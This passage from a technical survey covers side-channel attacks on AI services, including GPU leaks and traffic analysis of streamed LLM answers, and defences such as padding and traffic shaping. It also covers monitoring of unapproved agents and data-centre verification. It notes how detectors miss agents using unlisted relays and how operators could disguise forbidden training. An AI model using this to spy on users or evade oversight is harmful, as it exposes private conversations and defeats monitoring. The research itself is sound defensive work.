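Providers of the largest models offer few opportunities for these attacks. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a model with 400 billion parameters take up 400 gigabytes, which requires at least five GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. With the memory needed for users' conversations, such a model can fill an eight-GPU server and leave no room for another tenant. The provider's customers can only send prompts to the model, so they cannot run a spy program on the server, although they may be able to test for shared prompt caches.

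Smaller models can use a fraction of a GPU, and sharing is more plausible on university clusters, company workstations and cheap rented servers. Song and colleagues consider a server in which different customers rent individual GPUs. This is probably the most realistic arrangement in these experiments, but it also revealed the least.

*NVBleed* reports a leak between virtual machines on Google's cloud, but Zhang and colleagues had rented a single four-GPU machine and divided it into two virtual machines themselves. Their result shows that the counters can reveal traffic across virtual machines, but not that one Google customer can spy on another. The GPUs were P100s and V100s, which predate the A100, and the researchers left newer versions of NVLink for future work.

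None of these attackers had to find the victim first. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers placed programs on a chosen target's machine in Google Cloud Run, so finding the victim is possible in some services. A complete attack would require both this step and the spying, so it would be less likely to succeed than the spying alone.

The processor-cache attacks mainly concern people who run models on their own computers. A malicious program running under the user's account can often read that user's documents directly, so it may not need a side channel. The leak is more serious where the system separates users or restricts which files applications can open. Adiletta and Sunar include one such scenario, a company server shared by several employees.

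### Separate hardware and other remedies

Exclusive hardware is the most dependable remedy because it removes the shared component. The victim does not always need exclusive use of a whole machine. Turning off the feature that lets two programs run on one core at the same time blocks the attack in *Detokenization Leaks*, though it can reduce performance by 25% to 35%. Fu and colleagues' spy detected nothing when it ran in a separate hardware partition of the same GPU. In Song and colleagues' main-memory experiment, moving the tenants to different memory controllers, which manage access to main memory, reduced the delay from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3. They did not measure the overhead of this placement.

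Information may still leak between partitions through other channels, such as power consumption. In an experiment by Fu and colleagues, a program in one partition sent a message by varying its power consumption, and a program in another partition decoded all 25,920 bits from the card's power readings. This required a cooperating sender, so it does not show that an ordinary workload would leak in the same way.

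Restricting performance counters is easy but has limited value. It would stop *NVBleed*'s attack between virtual machines, which depends on them. Within one machine, an attack using timing alone still identified the cartoon characters with an F1 score of 86.9%. Slowing the counters also leaves a good deal of information, since one reading a second still gave a score above 40%, compared with 2% for guessing. The other attacks in this section do not need these counters.

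Coarser timers help even less against some of the attacks. A program can make its own clock by counting the steps it completes, and SPARLEAK's method of reading the GPU cache does not use a timer. PolicySniff only needs to distinguish delays of about a tenth of a millisecond, so a clock thousands of times coarser than a nanosecond timer would work. Coarser timers would hinder the main-memory channel more, because its signal can be as small as 6 nanoseconds, but the spy program can time many reads together.

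Random noise can degrade the model's answers before it stops the attack. Chen and colleagues replaced 30% of the tokens chosen by sparse attention with random ones. For the Llama model, the attack's success rate fell from 90% to 73%, but the score for overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers fell from 0.48 to 0.16.

Making the activity constant works better than making it random. When Song and colleagues made the victim use 256 megabytes of main memory whatever its secret, the accuracy of an attacker who retrained with the defence in place fell from 96% to 47%, no better than guessing. The victim must use that memory and bandwidth even when it doesn't need them, and the researchers did not measure the effect on a real service. Oblivious RAM applies the same principle to table lookups, so it should also protect a tokenizer from a neighbouring tenant.

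Some secrets can be kept out of the model. Fu and colleagues moved the approval rule into a separate program that checked each action after the model had proposed it. The classifier's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 37.5%, counting missing answers as errors. The separate program was given reliable information about what each action was and whether the user had authorised it, which a real agent system would have to work out itself. A user's question cannot be kept out of the model, because the model has to process it to answer.

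## Tests of padding, batching and traffic shaping

An AI service can make its encrypted traffic less revealing by padding messages, grouping tokens, adding fake packets or sending everything on a schedule. In published tests, the first three methods reduced what an on-path observer could learn, but the observer could often still recognise a topic. A strict schedule can hide almost everything, but it uses much more bandwidth or adds long delays. Several large providers have added random padding since 2024. Microsoft does not consider the remaining risk a practical one, while the NetEcho team recovered conversations from applications whose suppliers had defences. These findings mostly concern different connections, so they conflict less than they seem to.

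### Random padding

Cloudflare, which runs network infrastructure and hosts AI models, began padding its streamed answers in March 2024, after the *What Was Your Prompt?* researchers contacted it. A sample in Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* shows each piece of the answer sent with an extra field, "p", which holds a string of random length.

| Piece | Length in characters | Padding | Total |
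|---|---|---|---|
| "portugal" | 8 | 37 | 45 |
| " is" | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| " a" | 2 | 29 | 31 |
| " southern" | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| " European" | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| " country" | 8 | 15 | 23 |
| " located" | 8 | 35 | 43 |

The smallest message carries one of the longest tokens, " southern", so an observer can no longer find a token's length by subtracting a constant from the message's size. Customers did not have to change their software.

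In this sample, the padding adds 136 characters to 47 characters of text. This overhead is modest in practice, because the formatting around a token is often much larger. For example, NetEcho measured 264 bytes of formatting per token on DeepSeek's developer interface. Padding also does not delay the text, but it leaves the number of messages and the gaps between them unchanged.

In Whisper Leak, McDonald and Bar Or tested Microsoft's padding by recording Azure's GPT-4o mini with and without it, using the same money-laundering task as before. Padding lowered the AUPRC of their LightGBM classifier from 97.5% to 92.9%. They attribute the remaining leak to timing and to patterns in the cumulative sizes.

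Timing alone probably does not explain the whole score with padding. In the main experiment, LightGBM scored only 77.2% on this service using just the gaps between records. Either the padded sizes still carried information or the gaps were more revealing in the new recordings. Testing sizes and gaps separately would have shown which, but McDonald and Bar Or report only the combined score.

### Random and fixed padding over many observations

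Random padding also weakens if the observer sees the same secret many times. Suppose an AI agent sends a report every morning that always begins with the same word. There are two possible words, one with four characters and the other with seven. The server adds 0 to 31 characters of padding, with each amount equally likely.

The short word then produces messages of 4 to 35 characters, and the long word produces messages of 7 to 38. A message of 7 to 35 characters tells the observer nothing, because it is equally likely with either word. But a message of fewer than 7 characters must contain the short word, and one of more than 35 must contain the long word. Each morning has a 3 in 32 chance of giving the answer away. If the observer guesses until that happens, then after *n* mornings

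probability of being right = 1 − ½ × (29/32)ⁿ

| Mornings observed | Random padding | Padding to a fixed 16 characters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | 50% |
| 10 | 81.3% | 50% |
| 25 | 95.7% | 50% |
| 50 | 99.6% | 50% |

Fixed padding makes every message the same size, so observing more messages reveals nothing further. It also adds less data than random padding in this example. On The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2025), McDonald put the average English token at around four and a half characters. Padding each token to 16 characters therefore adds about 11.5 on average, compared with 15.5 for the random method. However, an unusually long token needs either a visible second message or a larger fixed size for every message.

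The weakness matters most for automated tasks and recurring stock phrases, since people rarely ask exactly the same private question 25 times. Different tokens in one answer can also each give evidence about its topic, though each may add only a little.

It is unclear how closely OpenAI's padding resembles either method. According to OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, a documentation page for its Java library, the padding is meant to "normalize payload sizes", which suggests making them equal. Microsoft describes the same padding as random text of variable length. The documentation does not give the range of lengths, but anyone with an account could measure it.

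### Batching

Batching sends several tokens together, so an observer sees only their total length. Suppose token lengths from one to seven characters are equally common. Each length then carries log₂(7) = 2.8 bits of information, and a 200-token answer reveals up to about 560 bits. If the server sends five tokens at a time, each total carries about 4.2 bits, and the 40 totals carry about 168 bits.

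That is a large loss for someone trying to reconstruct the wording. Recognising a topic is much easier, because a yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit. Most of the 168 bits are unrelated to the topic, but a classifier needs only a small part of them.

McDonald and Bar Or simulated batching by adding up the sizes and gaps of consecutive records in their existing recordings. For most of the services they tried, groups of five or more removed the majority of the risk. For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, however, the attack's AUPRC fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%, and they could not explain why.

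Some real services leaked more than this simulation would suggest. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5 Plus, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent 4.4 to 17.7 tokens per message, yet the attack scored between 84.0% and 99.1% against them. One possible reason is that the simulation puts the same number of tokens in every group. A real server may instead send whatever tokens have accumulated after a certain time, and the size of each message would then reveal how fast the model was writing. Nobody knows how much these three services would have leaked without batching, so this comparison does not measure how much batching helped them.

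NetEcho allows a somewhat better comparison, because Zhang and colleagues tested GPT models with and without token grouping. A chatbot built on GPT sent one token per record, while OpenAI's API put two tokens in 98% of its packets. A classifier choosing among ten topics was right 92.0% of the time on the chatbot's medical conversations and 73.0% on the API's. For legal conversations, the figures were 89.2% and 80.7%. Even grouping tokens in pairs therefore seems to help, but the classifier's accuracy remains far above the 10% expected from guessing.

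Sending tokens in small groups causes little delay. If a model generates 50 tokens a second, a group of five takes 0.1 seconds and a group of 17.7 takes about 0.35 seconds. Much larger groups make the text arrive in noticeable jumps, so developers tend to avoid them.

### Injected packets

A server can also send fake packets among the real ones, which disguises both size and timing without delaying any text. McDonald and Bar Or simulated this by adding packets of realistic sizes at random intervals averaging half the usual gap between real packets. The table shows AUPRC for four of the eight services they tested.

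| Service | Sizes alone, before and after | Gaps alone, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 90.0% → 72.1% | 70.4% → 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Azure) | 87.8% → 70.8% | 63.7% → 60.9% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.2% → 93.8% | 79.6% → 75.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 81.0% → 81.7% | 82.2% → 81.7% |

The method typically doubled or tripled the traffic, with almost no benefit for Gemini and a modest one for GPT-4o mini. McDonald and Bar Or still favour it over sending at a constant rate, because providers usually have bandwidth to spare and users notice delay.

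Zhang and colleagues ran a similar simulation in which they inserted copies of existing packets at random places. They report that accuracy fell by an average of only 2% with up to 20% fake packets, but this average seems to combine several rates from 1% to 20%. At 20%, accuracy fell to 30% in one of the six tests and stayed between 77% and 98% in the others. When they added as many fake packets as real ones, accuracy fell to between 12% and 39%.

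That is a much larger effect than in Whisper Leak for a similar amount of extra traffic. The two groups used different tasks and measures, but how the classifiers were trained may also explain part of the gap. If Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on recordings without fake packets, it could not have learned to ignore them. A real observer could record traffic from the defended service and retrain the classifier.

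### Sending at a constant rate

A server that sends messages of equal size at equal intervals hides token lengths, bursts and changes in speed. When it has no text to send, it sends meaningless data. A model generating 50 tokens a second produces about 225 characters in that second, so a 32-character message every tenth of a second would usually keep up.

But if the messages stop when the answer does, an observer can count them to find its length to within 32 characters. To hide the length completely, the server would have to send messages continuously, which at this rate comes to 27.6 million characters a day. A user who reads 20 answers of 900 characters in that time needs only 18,000, so the server would send about 1,500 times as much as necessary. Padding each answer's duration to the next multiple of ten seconds would add far less traffic, and an observer would learn only the rounded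 duration.

### Differentially private shaping

Sabzi, Vora and colleagues (2023) designed *NetShaper* to provide a measurable guarantee without always sending at the maximum rate. The system holds outgoing data in a queue. At regular intervals, it adds a random number to the queue's size in bytes and sends the total number of bytes. If the total is larger than the queue, the system fills the difference with meaningless data, which a matching device at the other end discards. If the total is smaller, some of the real data must wait.

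The random number provides differential privacy, a guarantee that computer scientists first developed for databases. In NetShaper, it applies to pairs of data streams that count as neighbours. Two streams are neighbours if, within any window of a chosen length, the differences between the amounts they produce in each interval add up to no more than Δ bytes. For neighbouring streams S and S′ and any set R of possible traffic patterns,

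P(S produces a pattern in R) ≤ e^ε × P(S′ produces a pattern in R) + δ

Here ε is the privacy loss, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. δ allows for a small chance of failure, and Sabzi and colleagues set it to one in a million. Leaving δ aside, traffic can change an observer's odds by a factor of at most e^ε. Streams that differ by more than Δ get a weaker guarantee.

Privacy loss accumulates because every interval gives the observer another noisy measurement. Sabzi and colleagues calculated the accumulated loss for video with measurements every second and a loss of 1 per five-second window. The last column applies their results to an observer who starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 that a stream contains a particular secret.

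| Length of stream | Total loss ε | Maximum change in the odds | Highest probability the observer can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1 | 2.7 times | 0.03% |
| 5 minutes | 8.92 | About 7,500 times | 43% |
| 1 hour | 38.8 | About 7 × 10¹⁶ times | Practically 100% |

Adding up the losses from all five-second windows would give 60 after five minutes and 720 after an hour. The actual totals are lower because the random errors are independent and rarely all help the observer. Even so, the guarantee is almost meaningless after an hour. This accumulation matters mainly for secrets that affect the traffic throughout a long conversation, such as a topic the user keeps returning to. If two conversations differ in only one short answer, only the intervals around that answer add to the loss.

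A smaller ε requires more noise. For a single measurement, NetShaper draws the random number from a normal distribution with standard deviation

σ = (Δ / ε) × √(2 ln(1.25 / δ))

so halving ε doubles the noise. In the video test, Δ was 2.5 megabytes. A total loss of 1 over four measurements required a standard deviation of 18 megabytes, while a loss of 200 required less than 0.3. The largest five-second video segment was only 1.7 megabytes. At the stronger setting, the noise is so much larger than the video that the system would mostly either send nothing or send the maximum that its operator allows.

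Shorter intervals reduce the delay but give the observer more measurements. Sabzi and colleagues timed 1.4-kilobyte replies while 128 clients used the system. The last column is an estimate based on the noise needed to keep the loss the same, which grows with the square root of the number of measurements.

| Interval | Average response time | Measurements per second | Noise needed for the same guarantee |
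|---|---|---|---|
| 100 milliseconds | 77 milliseconds | 10 | 1 |
| 50 milliseconds | 51 milliseconds | 20 | 1.4 times as much |
| 10 milliseconds | 30 milliseconds | 100 | 3.2 times as much |

In practice, much weaker settings stopped the attacks that Sabzi and colleagues tried. Without shaping, their best classifier identified which of 40 videos someone was watching with 99% accuracy. With shaping, it failed at privacy losses of up to about 1,000, even though they had trained it on shaped traffic. Even a loss of 200 gives no meaningful guarantee, since e²⁰⁰ is about 10⁸⁷. An operator who chooses such a setting for its low overhead is therefore relying on the weakness of current classifiers, as is one who uses random padding.

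NetShaper added about a thousandth as much traffic as sending at a constant rate did. This comparison somewhat favours NetShaper, because the constant-rate system had to send enough traffic for 1,000 clients at all times. An older method, which pads every web page to the size of the largest, added less traffic than NetShaper until more than 40 connections shared the system. Sharing helps because the same noise protects everyone's traffic, so NetShaper would suit an office gateway better than a single home user.

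Sabzi and colleagues tested video and web pages, not language models. Text would need far less bandwidth in absolute terms. If Δ were 1,000 bytes, the ratio of noise to Δ from the video test would give noise with a standard deviation of about 7 kilobytes per interval, which is trivial for most connections. Delay would be a bigger problem. About half of the noise values are negative, so text would often have to wait for a later interval, and a reader would notice the wait if intervals were one second long.

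### Sending the whole answer at once

The simplest remedy is to turn off streaming, which is among Microsoft's advice to users concerned about privacy. Turning it off removes the sequence of token lengths and gaps, leaving one total size and one delay. The user has to wait for the whole answer, about four seconds for 200 tokens at 50 tokens a second.

The total size can still reveal something about the answer. If answers vary from one character to 4,000, the exact length reveals up to 12 bits, enough to distinguish a short refusal from a long explanation. Padding every answer to the next multiple of 1,000 characters leaves only four possible sizes, or at most two bits. The delay reveals roughly the same information as the size, as the experiment on labelled reviews showed, so a provider that pads answers should also delay each one until the next of a few fixed release times.

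This remedy works less well for agents because every call to a model or tool still creates a burst, even if each reply arrives in one piece. Pouryousef and colleagues argue that defences have to change the overall shape of the traffic, because bursts provide most of the fingerprint in their benchmark. They discuss padding, batching and shaping but do not test them.

### What providers have done

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying companies about Whisper Leak in June 2025. By November, four had responded with fixes. Cloudflare had already acted in 2024.

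| Provider | Date | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | March 2024 | Random-length "p" field |
| OpenAI | August 2025 | Extra field called "obfuscation" |
| xAI | August 2025 | A fix that McDonald and Bar Or do not describe |
| Mistral | September 2025 | Extra field called "p" |
| Microsoft | October 2025 | The same kind of field as OpenAI, on models hosted by Azure |

Cloudflare pads the output of the models it hosts, as well as streams from other providers that pass through its AI Gateway service. OpenAI documents the obfuscation field as on by default in its Java library, and for chat completions in its Ruby library. Developers can switch it off to save bandwidth if they trust the network between their application and OpenAI. The description of Mistral's mitigation comes from Microsoft.

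Other providers declined to make changes or did not reply, and McDonald and Bar Or do not name them. The researchers write that they notified 28 providers, but the 28 services they tested came from only 11 companies, so they may have counted services rather than providers.

### Applications built on another company's model

A model provider's padding protects only the connection it is sent on. Many people use a chatbot made by another firm, whose server decrypts the provider's stream, removes the padding and sends the text to the user in a new, unpadded stream. Someone on the user's Wi-Fi sees only this second stream.

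Zhang and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of deployment for NetEcho, published in October 2025. They considered only one of them fully defended.

| Deployment | Examples | Defence on the user's connection |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own chatbot, open model | DeepSeek | None |
| Developer interface, open model | DeepSeek | One to three tokens per packet |
| Company's own chatbot, proprietary model | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini | Batching and padding |
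| Developer interface, proprietary model | GPT, Claude, Gemini | About two tokens per packet |
| Another firm's chatbot, supplier uses batching | Harvey AI, Glass Health | None |
| Another firm's chatbot, supplier uses padding | Applications that use Cloudflare, LMArena | None |
| Developer interface on a firm's own server | FastChat | Groups that vary with speculative decoding |

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues knew of no company except Cloudflare that claimed to pad its API traffic, but OpenAI had introduced its obfuscation field two months before they published. They may have collected their data before that change. They also calculated some traffic features from the decrypted text of the replies, which would not have revealed padding.

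"Fully defended" also overstates the protection. Zhang and colleagues attacked the other six kinds of deployment but not this one, where an observer sees only packets of several thousand bytes. Such packets probably hide most of the wording but not everything, because AgentPrint, also by Zhang and colleagues, recognised customised chatbots on OpenAI's own website from the traffic of their tools. AgentPrint argues that the traffic of ordinary text chatbots reveals little beyond the length and frequency of conversations, but Whisper Leak's results do not support this for services without padding.

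NetEcho reports that firms rarely add padding themselves because common software for building chatbots does not support it. A developer would have to change how the server packages text and how the web page unpacks it. On a developer interface, padding could add an unfamiliar field that breaks customers' programs, which may be a bigger obstacle than the programming work.

Some tools split up text that a supplier has grouped into larger chunks. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow To Stream*, a help page for developers, treats Azure's large chunks as a fault and offers a function that streams each word separately. If a firm runs this function on its server, message sizes on the user's connection again reflect word lengths.

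A firm that controls both its server and its web page can overcome these obstacles. Cloudflare's padding field required no changes from customers, and OpenAI added one to a format that much of the industry copies. TLS 1.3 also allows padding below the application level, so the web page would not have to handle it. Most firms could therefore add padding, but they need a reason to do it and ideally a framework that does it by default.

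### How much risk remains

Microsoft concluded that the padding on Azure reduces the attack to a level that is "no longer a practical risk". McDonald and Bar Or write more cautiously in their paper that this is likely true with current attack techniques, but that better ones could change it.

Their published numbers do not establish even the cautious version of the claim. Padded traffic from Azure's GPT-4o mini had an AUPRC of 92.9%. The same service without padding scored 93.4% in the main experiment, and McDonald and Bar Or projected 100% precision at 5% recall for it. The two scores are so close that the padded result offers little reassurance, although they come from separate recordings and are not strictly comparable. Microsoft may also have seen precision figures for padded traffic that it did not publish.

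However, NetEcho does not refute Microsoft's conclusion. Zhang and colleagues recovered text from connections where the padding was absent or had already ended at a firm's server. Their most relevant evidence is a simulation in which padding hid all token lengths. The classifier did only as well as it had earlier using the number of tokens that arrived together. The table shows how often it chose the right topic from ten options.

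| Service | Medical, lengths visible | Medical, lengths hidden | Legal, lengths visible | Legal, lengths hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek chatbot | 98.2% | 73.3% | 92.9% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek developer interface | 93.7% | 72.6% | 88.7% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3 with speculative decoding | 91.6% | 77.7% | 89.6% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o developer interface | 73.0% | 11.0% | 80.7% | 10.1% |

On these figures, complete padding would make the attack on GPT-4o no better than guessing, but the other services would still leak substantially. Microsoft's conclusion could therefore hold for the GPT model it tested but not for some of the other models on Azure.

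Whisper Leak reports the opposite result for timing. A classifier using only timing gaps reached an AUPRC of 81.8% for GPT-4o mini on Azure, but 61.0% for DeepSeek-R1 on the same cloud. The results probably differ because Whisper Leak used the length of each gap, while NetEcho only counted how many tokens arrived together. A GPT service may therefore leak through timing in a way that NetEcho did not measure.

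Settling the question would require new recordings of padded streams from several models, including DeepSeek, on the connection that reaches the user. Researchers would have to train their classifiers on the padded traffic and report results for sizes and gaps separately. Measuring precision for rare topics would also take about 150,000 background conversations, by the earlier calculation. A second test would run NetEcho on the same streams, count the specific facts it recovers, such as the correct diagnosis, and compare the result with a randomly chosen conversation from the same application. Recording the same users and automated tasks many times would show how quickly random padding loses its effect. The survey of applications would be easiest to update, because researchers can record their own traffic to a few dozen popular chatbots and see which still send a separate message for every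 word.

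## Monitoring AI workloads by their traffic without learning their secrets

An employer can use traffic patterns to look for unapproved AI agents, and an inspector could use them to check that a data centre is doing the work its owner declared. Neither use is well tested. Network records have revealed the number and layout of training jobs in a working data centre, but the best evidence that training can be distinguished from inference (running a finished model) comes from measurements of electric current. A monitoring device can protect large secrets, such as a model's weights, by reporting only a few bits, but even a few bits can reveal a small secret.

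### Unapproved agents on company computers

In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis looked for agents on the employee's computer instead of on the network. They ran 12 synthetic agents and nine ordinary workloads on one Windows laptop. Most of the agents kept a connection to a model service open while running harmless commands. Three of the ordinary workloads were "behavioural twins", which ran the same scripts as an agent but connected to a non-AI service, such as a Python package index.

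| Detection rule | Agents found, of 12 | Ordinary workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| A script interpreter has a secure web connection and runs commands | 9 | 4 |
| Any program has a secure web connection and runs commands | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector, which also identifies the remote service | 12 | 0 |

Both simple rules flagged all three twins and a routine software installation. A twin behaves exactly like its agent, so a rule that ignores which service is at the other end gives both the same result.

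Agent Detector's perfect score overstates its likely accuracy in normal use. Canale and Soulis had corrected the program after seeing how it handled some of these cases, and they scanned each agent within seconds of its start. Normally the program scans once an hour. It identifies many services from Windows' temporary record of recently looked-up internet names, and in a separate test those entries expired within five minutes, so an hourly scan could miss them. The test also included only nine ordinary workloads, so zero false alarms is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 28%, at 95% confidence.

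The program missed an agent that reached its model through an unlisted relay server. Network traffic might help, because a streamed answer has a recognisable rhythm regardless of the server's name, and an agent often runs a command just after an answer ends. Canale and Soulis mention both clues but did not test them. They also point out that a network monitor cannot identify which program or user is responsible, and misses models that run on the laptop. AgentPrint's results suggest that traffic can identify known agents, but a classifier that can also infer conversation topics may reveal more than an employer should know. An employer could limit this by using traffic only to choose which computers to scan.

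### Proposals for inspecting data centres

Governments that agree to limit the training of powerful models would need a way to check one another's data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reviews the options. It draws on Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* for ideas such as logging values on the chips and re-running random parts of a training run to see whether the results match.

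One option Baker and colleagues describe is a network tap, a device that copies a random sample of the data passing between servers or chips. Secured computers would re-run some of the recorded instructions to check that the instructions do what the operator claims. Software would then check that the declared program accounts for the whole sample, a step Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem. The volume of data is another difficulty, since a link carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds.

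These taps read the contents of the traffic, so the operator would have to leave it unencrypted or give the secured computers the keys. A monitor that used only the sizes, times and directions of transmissions could work on encrypted traffic without the keys. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of classifying a server's work by its communication pattern as medium, but warns that training and inference may divide work among chips in similar ways. An operator could also disguise forbidden work as permitted work, and tests so far cover only some of the ways to do this.

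### What network switches reveal about training

The closest test on real traffic had a different purpose. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, wanted to find out why customers' training jobs on a commercial platform were running slowly. Their software uses the platform's map of its machines and the switches' records of each transfer, including its start time, source, destination, size and duration. It works in three steps:

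1. It groups GPUs that exchange data, then merges groups that occupy exactly the same machines, because GPUs inside one machine can communicate without using the network.
2. It works out what each connection is for. When GPUs hold successive layers of a model, they pass on intermediate results in transfers of equal size. When they hold copies of the same layers, they combine their corrections at the end of each training step, in larger transfers of varying size.
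3. It uses the end of each round of corrections to mark the end of a training step.

The software found 19 training jobs on 2,880 GPUs from one minute of records, and the users confirmed this finding. It classified every connection correctly in five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each. In another job of that size, its reconstructed timeline was within 0.3% of the training software's measurements.

The results are strong, but the software assumes that the jobs are training runs. A model answering customers' questions from several machines would also form a group of communicating GPUs. The experiment shows that an inspector could count large jobs and measure their size, but not that the inspector could tell training from inference by the traffic.

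### Evidence from electric current

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded 930 five-second traces of the current drawn by one NVIDIA H200. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a method closer to confirming a declaration. Kimpson trained the detector only on recordings of permitted work (idling, reading prompts and generating tokens), and it flagged anything that looked different. It caught all 188 training episodes hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

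At that false-alarm rate, which looks low for one GPU, a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. An inspector could wait for many GPUs to raise alarms together, since large training jobs use thousands. Kimpson's experiment produced only one false alarm, which is too few to estimate the rate well, and it used only one GPU and a small model of 168 million parameters.

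The method also depends on complete recordings of the permitted work. In one test, Kimpson left idling and prompt reading out of the recordings used to teach the detector what was normal, but included idling in those used to set its alarm threshold. This set the threshold so high that the detector missed all 188 episodes and gave no false alarms. An inspector can reveal this fault by running some known training. The working detector always flagged such training, while the faulty one almost never did.

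*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) presents a detector for whole data centres and tests it on simulated power traces, because real ones were not available.

### Confirming a declaration without showing the traffic

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device at the data centre's boundary that computes a hash of everything entering or leaving. The inspector receives only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator must supply the corresponding data to a secured facility. The facility checks that the data match the hashes and re-runs the work to see whether the declared model produces the recorded answers.

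If the operator has misreported a share *p* of the records, then *n* random checks catch at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 3,200 checks, the probability of finding at least one false record is 96% if one record in 1,000 is false, but only about 3% if one in 100,000 is. The number of checks needed does not depend on the total amount of traffic, which makes the method attractive for very large data centres.

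The device is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation handled 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries about 2,600 times as much. They cite existing equipment that runs at such speeds but say the full set-up still needs testing. The device also cannot reveal work whose results stay inside the building.

Another approach does not use network traffic. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents software that runs inside a confidential virtual machine and proves that a requested model produced a given output. In a prototype on Intel TDX, requests took 1.07 times as long for a decision tree and 2.13 times as long for a small neural network. The paper leaves side channels out of scope, so a host might still spy on the computation. Each proof covers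 one operation, so an inspector would need other evidence that no undeclared work was running elsewhere.

### What else an inspector could learn

The records that Jiang and colleagues used could also reveal the size of a model. Suppose 1,024 GPUs form groups of 16, and the GPUs within each group combine their corrections. Each of the 64 groups then holds a different part of the model. With a common method of combining corrections, each GPU sends nearly twice the size of its part in every step. If each sends about 4 gigabytes, its part takes up about 2 gigabytes, or a billion parameters at two bytes each. The whole model therefore has roughly 64 billion parameters. This estimate assumes a number of bytes per parameter and a method of combining corrections, but an expert could often guess both.

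The inspector would also learn how the company divides a model among its chips and how long each training step takes, both of which competitors would like to know. Traffic at the boundary reveals customer load. Cankaya and colleagues put the packaging around each streamed token at about 200 bytes, so 2 gigabytes of outgoing answers a second would mean roughly 10 million tokens a second. Other physical traces can reveal a model's architecture. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) cites earlier work that recovered it from a GPU's magnetic field and from traffic on a memory bus.

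Hashes protect the contents of messages much better, but an inspector could still test guesses at a short, predictable message unless each hash also covers a secret random value. The number of hashes could also reveal customer load unless the device sends them at a constant rate.

### Shaping the traffic before inspection

A company could hide these facts from the inspector by padding its transfers and sending them on a fixed schedule. But the inspector may need the original sizes and timing. Jiang and colleagues' software, for example, uses the gaps between transfers to find training steps and the sizes of transfers to identify connections. Constant traffic would hide the model's size and layout, but it would also hide the timing pattern that could show a training run is under way.

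Partial shaping might work if the secret and the answer the inspector needs depend on different features of the traffic. For example, rounding up the size of every transfer could hide the number of parameters without changing the rhythm. The company might object that the rhythm is also a secret, because it shows how efficiently the company trains. None of the traffic experiments described here measured how much an inspector could still learn from partly shaped traffic.

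Placing the devices in the right order can ease the conflict. Sabzi and colleagues designed NetShaper to run at any point in a network, so a company could place it outside the inspector's monitor. The monitor would then receive the original traffic, while outsiders would see only the shaped version. This protects the company from its internet provider, but the company still has to limit what the monitor sends to the inspector.

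### Reporting only a few bits

Baker and colleagues describe secured computers that take in large amounts of confidential data and release very little. The inspector would supply and guard the machines, while the operator would supervise the staff and control everything that leaves the room. The computers might release only a yes-or-no answer or a coarse figure, such as the number of active chips to the nearest thousand.

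If the computers give *k* yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2ᵏ possible sequences of answers. Let S be the secret and A the sequence. In the notation used earlier for mutual information,

I(S; A) ≤ H(A) ≤ k

The answers therefore reveal at most *k* bits about the secret, even if someone has programmed the computers to leak as much as possible. They also raise the inspector's chance of guessing the secret by a factor of at most 2ᵏ.

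| Secret | Bits needed to state it |
|---|---|
| Weights of a model with 400 billion parameters, at one byte each | 3.2 trillion |
| A random 128-bit encryption key | 128 |
| Number of GPUs in a job, in thousands, from 1 to 128 | 7 |
| Whether customer load has fallen since last year | 1 |

One answer a day for ten years comes to about 3,650 bits, about a billionth the size of the weights, so the limit protects the weights very well. But the same answers could reveal 28 encryption keys, and a competitor could learn from a single answer that customers are leaving.

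The limit holds only if nothing else about the answer varies. If the computers could reply at any second within an hour, the timing could carry another log₂(3,600) = 11.8 bits. They should therefore reply at a fixed time and never give a third response, such as an error message. If the answer is instead a coarse figure with 16 possible values, it counts as four bits.

Protecting small secrets also requires restricting the questions. If the operator knows a test in advance and can work out the correct answer, it can check the computers' reply against that answer before releasing the reply. A matching reply cannot contain a hidden message. Baker and colleagues also consider tests that the inspector does not fully disclose, and the operator could not check replies to those tests this way.

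False alarms also weaken the protection. Baker and colleagues suggest that an inspector could respond to an ambiguous result by asking for clarification, carrying out a focused investigation or demanding more intrusive checks. A monitor that often raises false alarms could therefore lead to inspections that expose far more of an honest company's secrets than the monitor's yes-or-no answers do.
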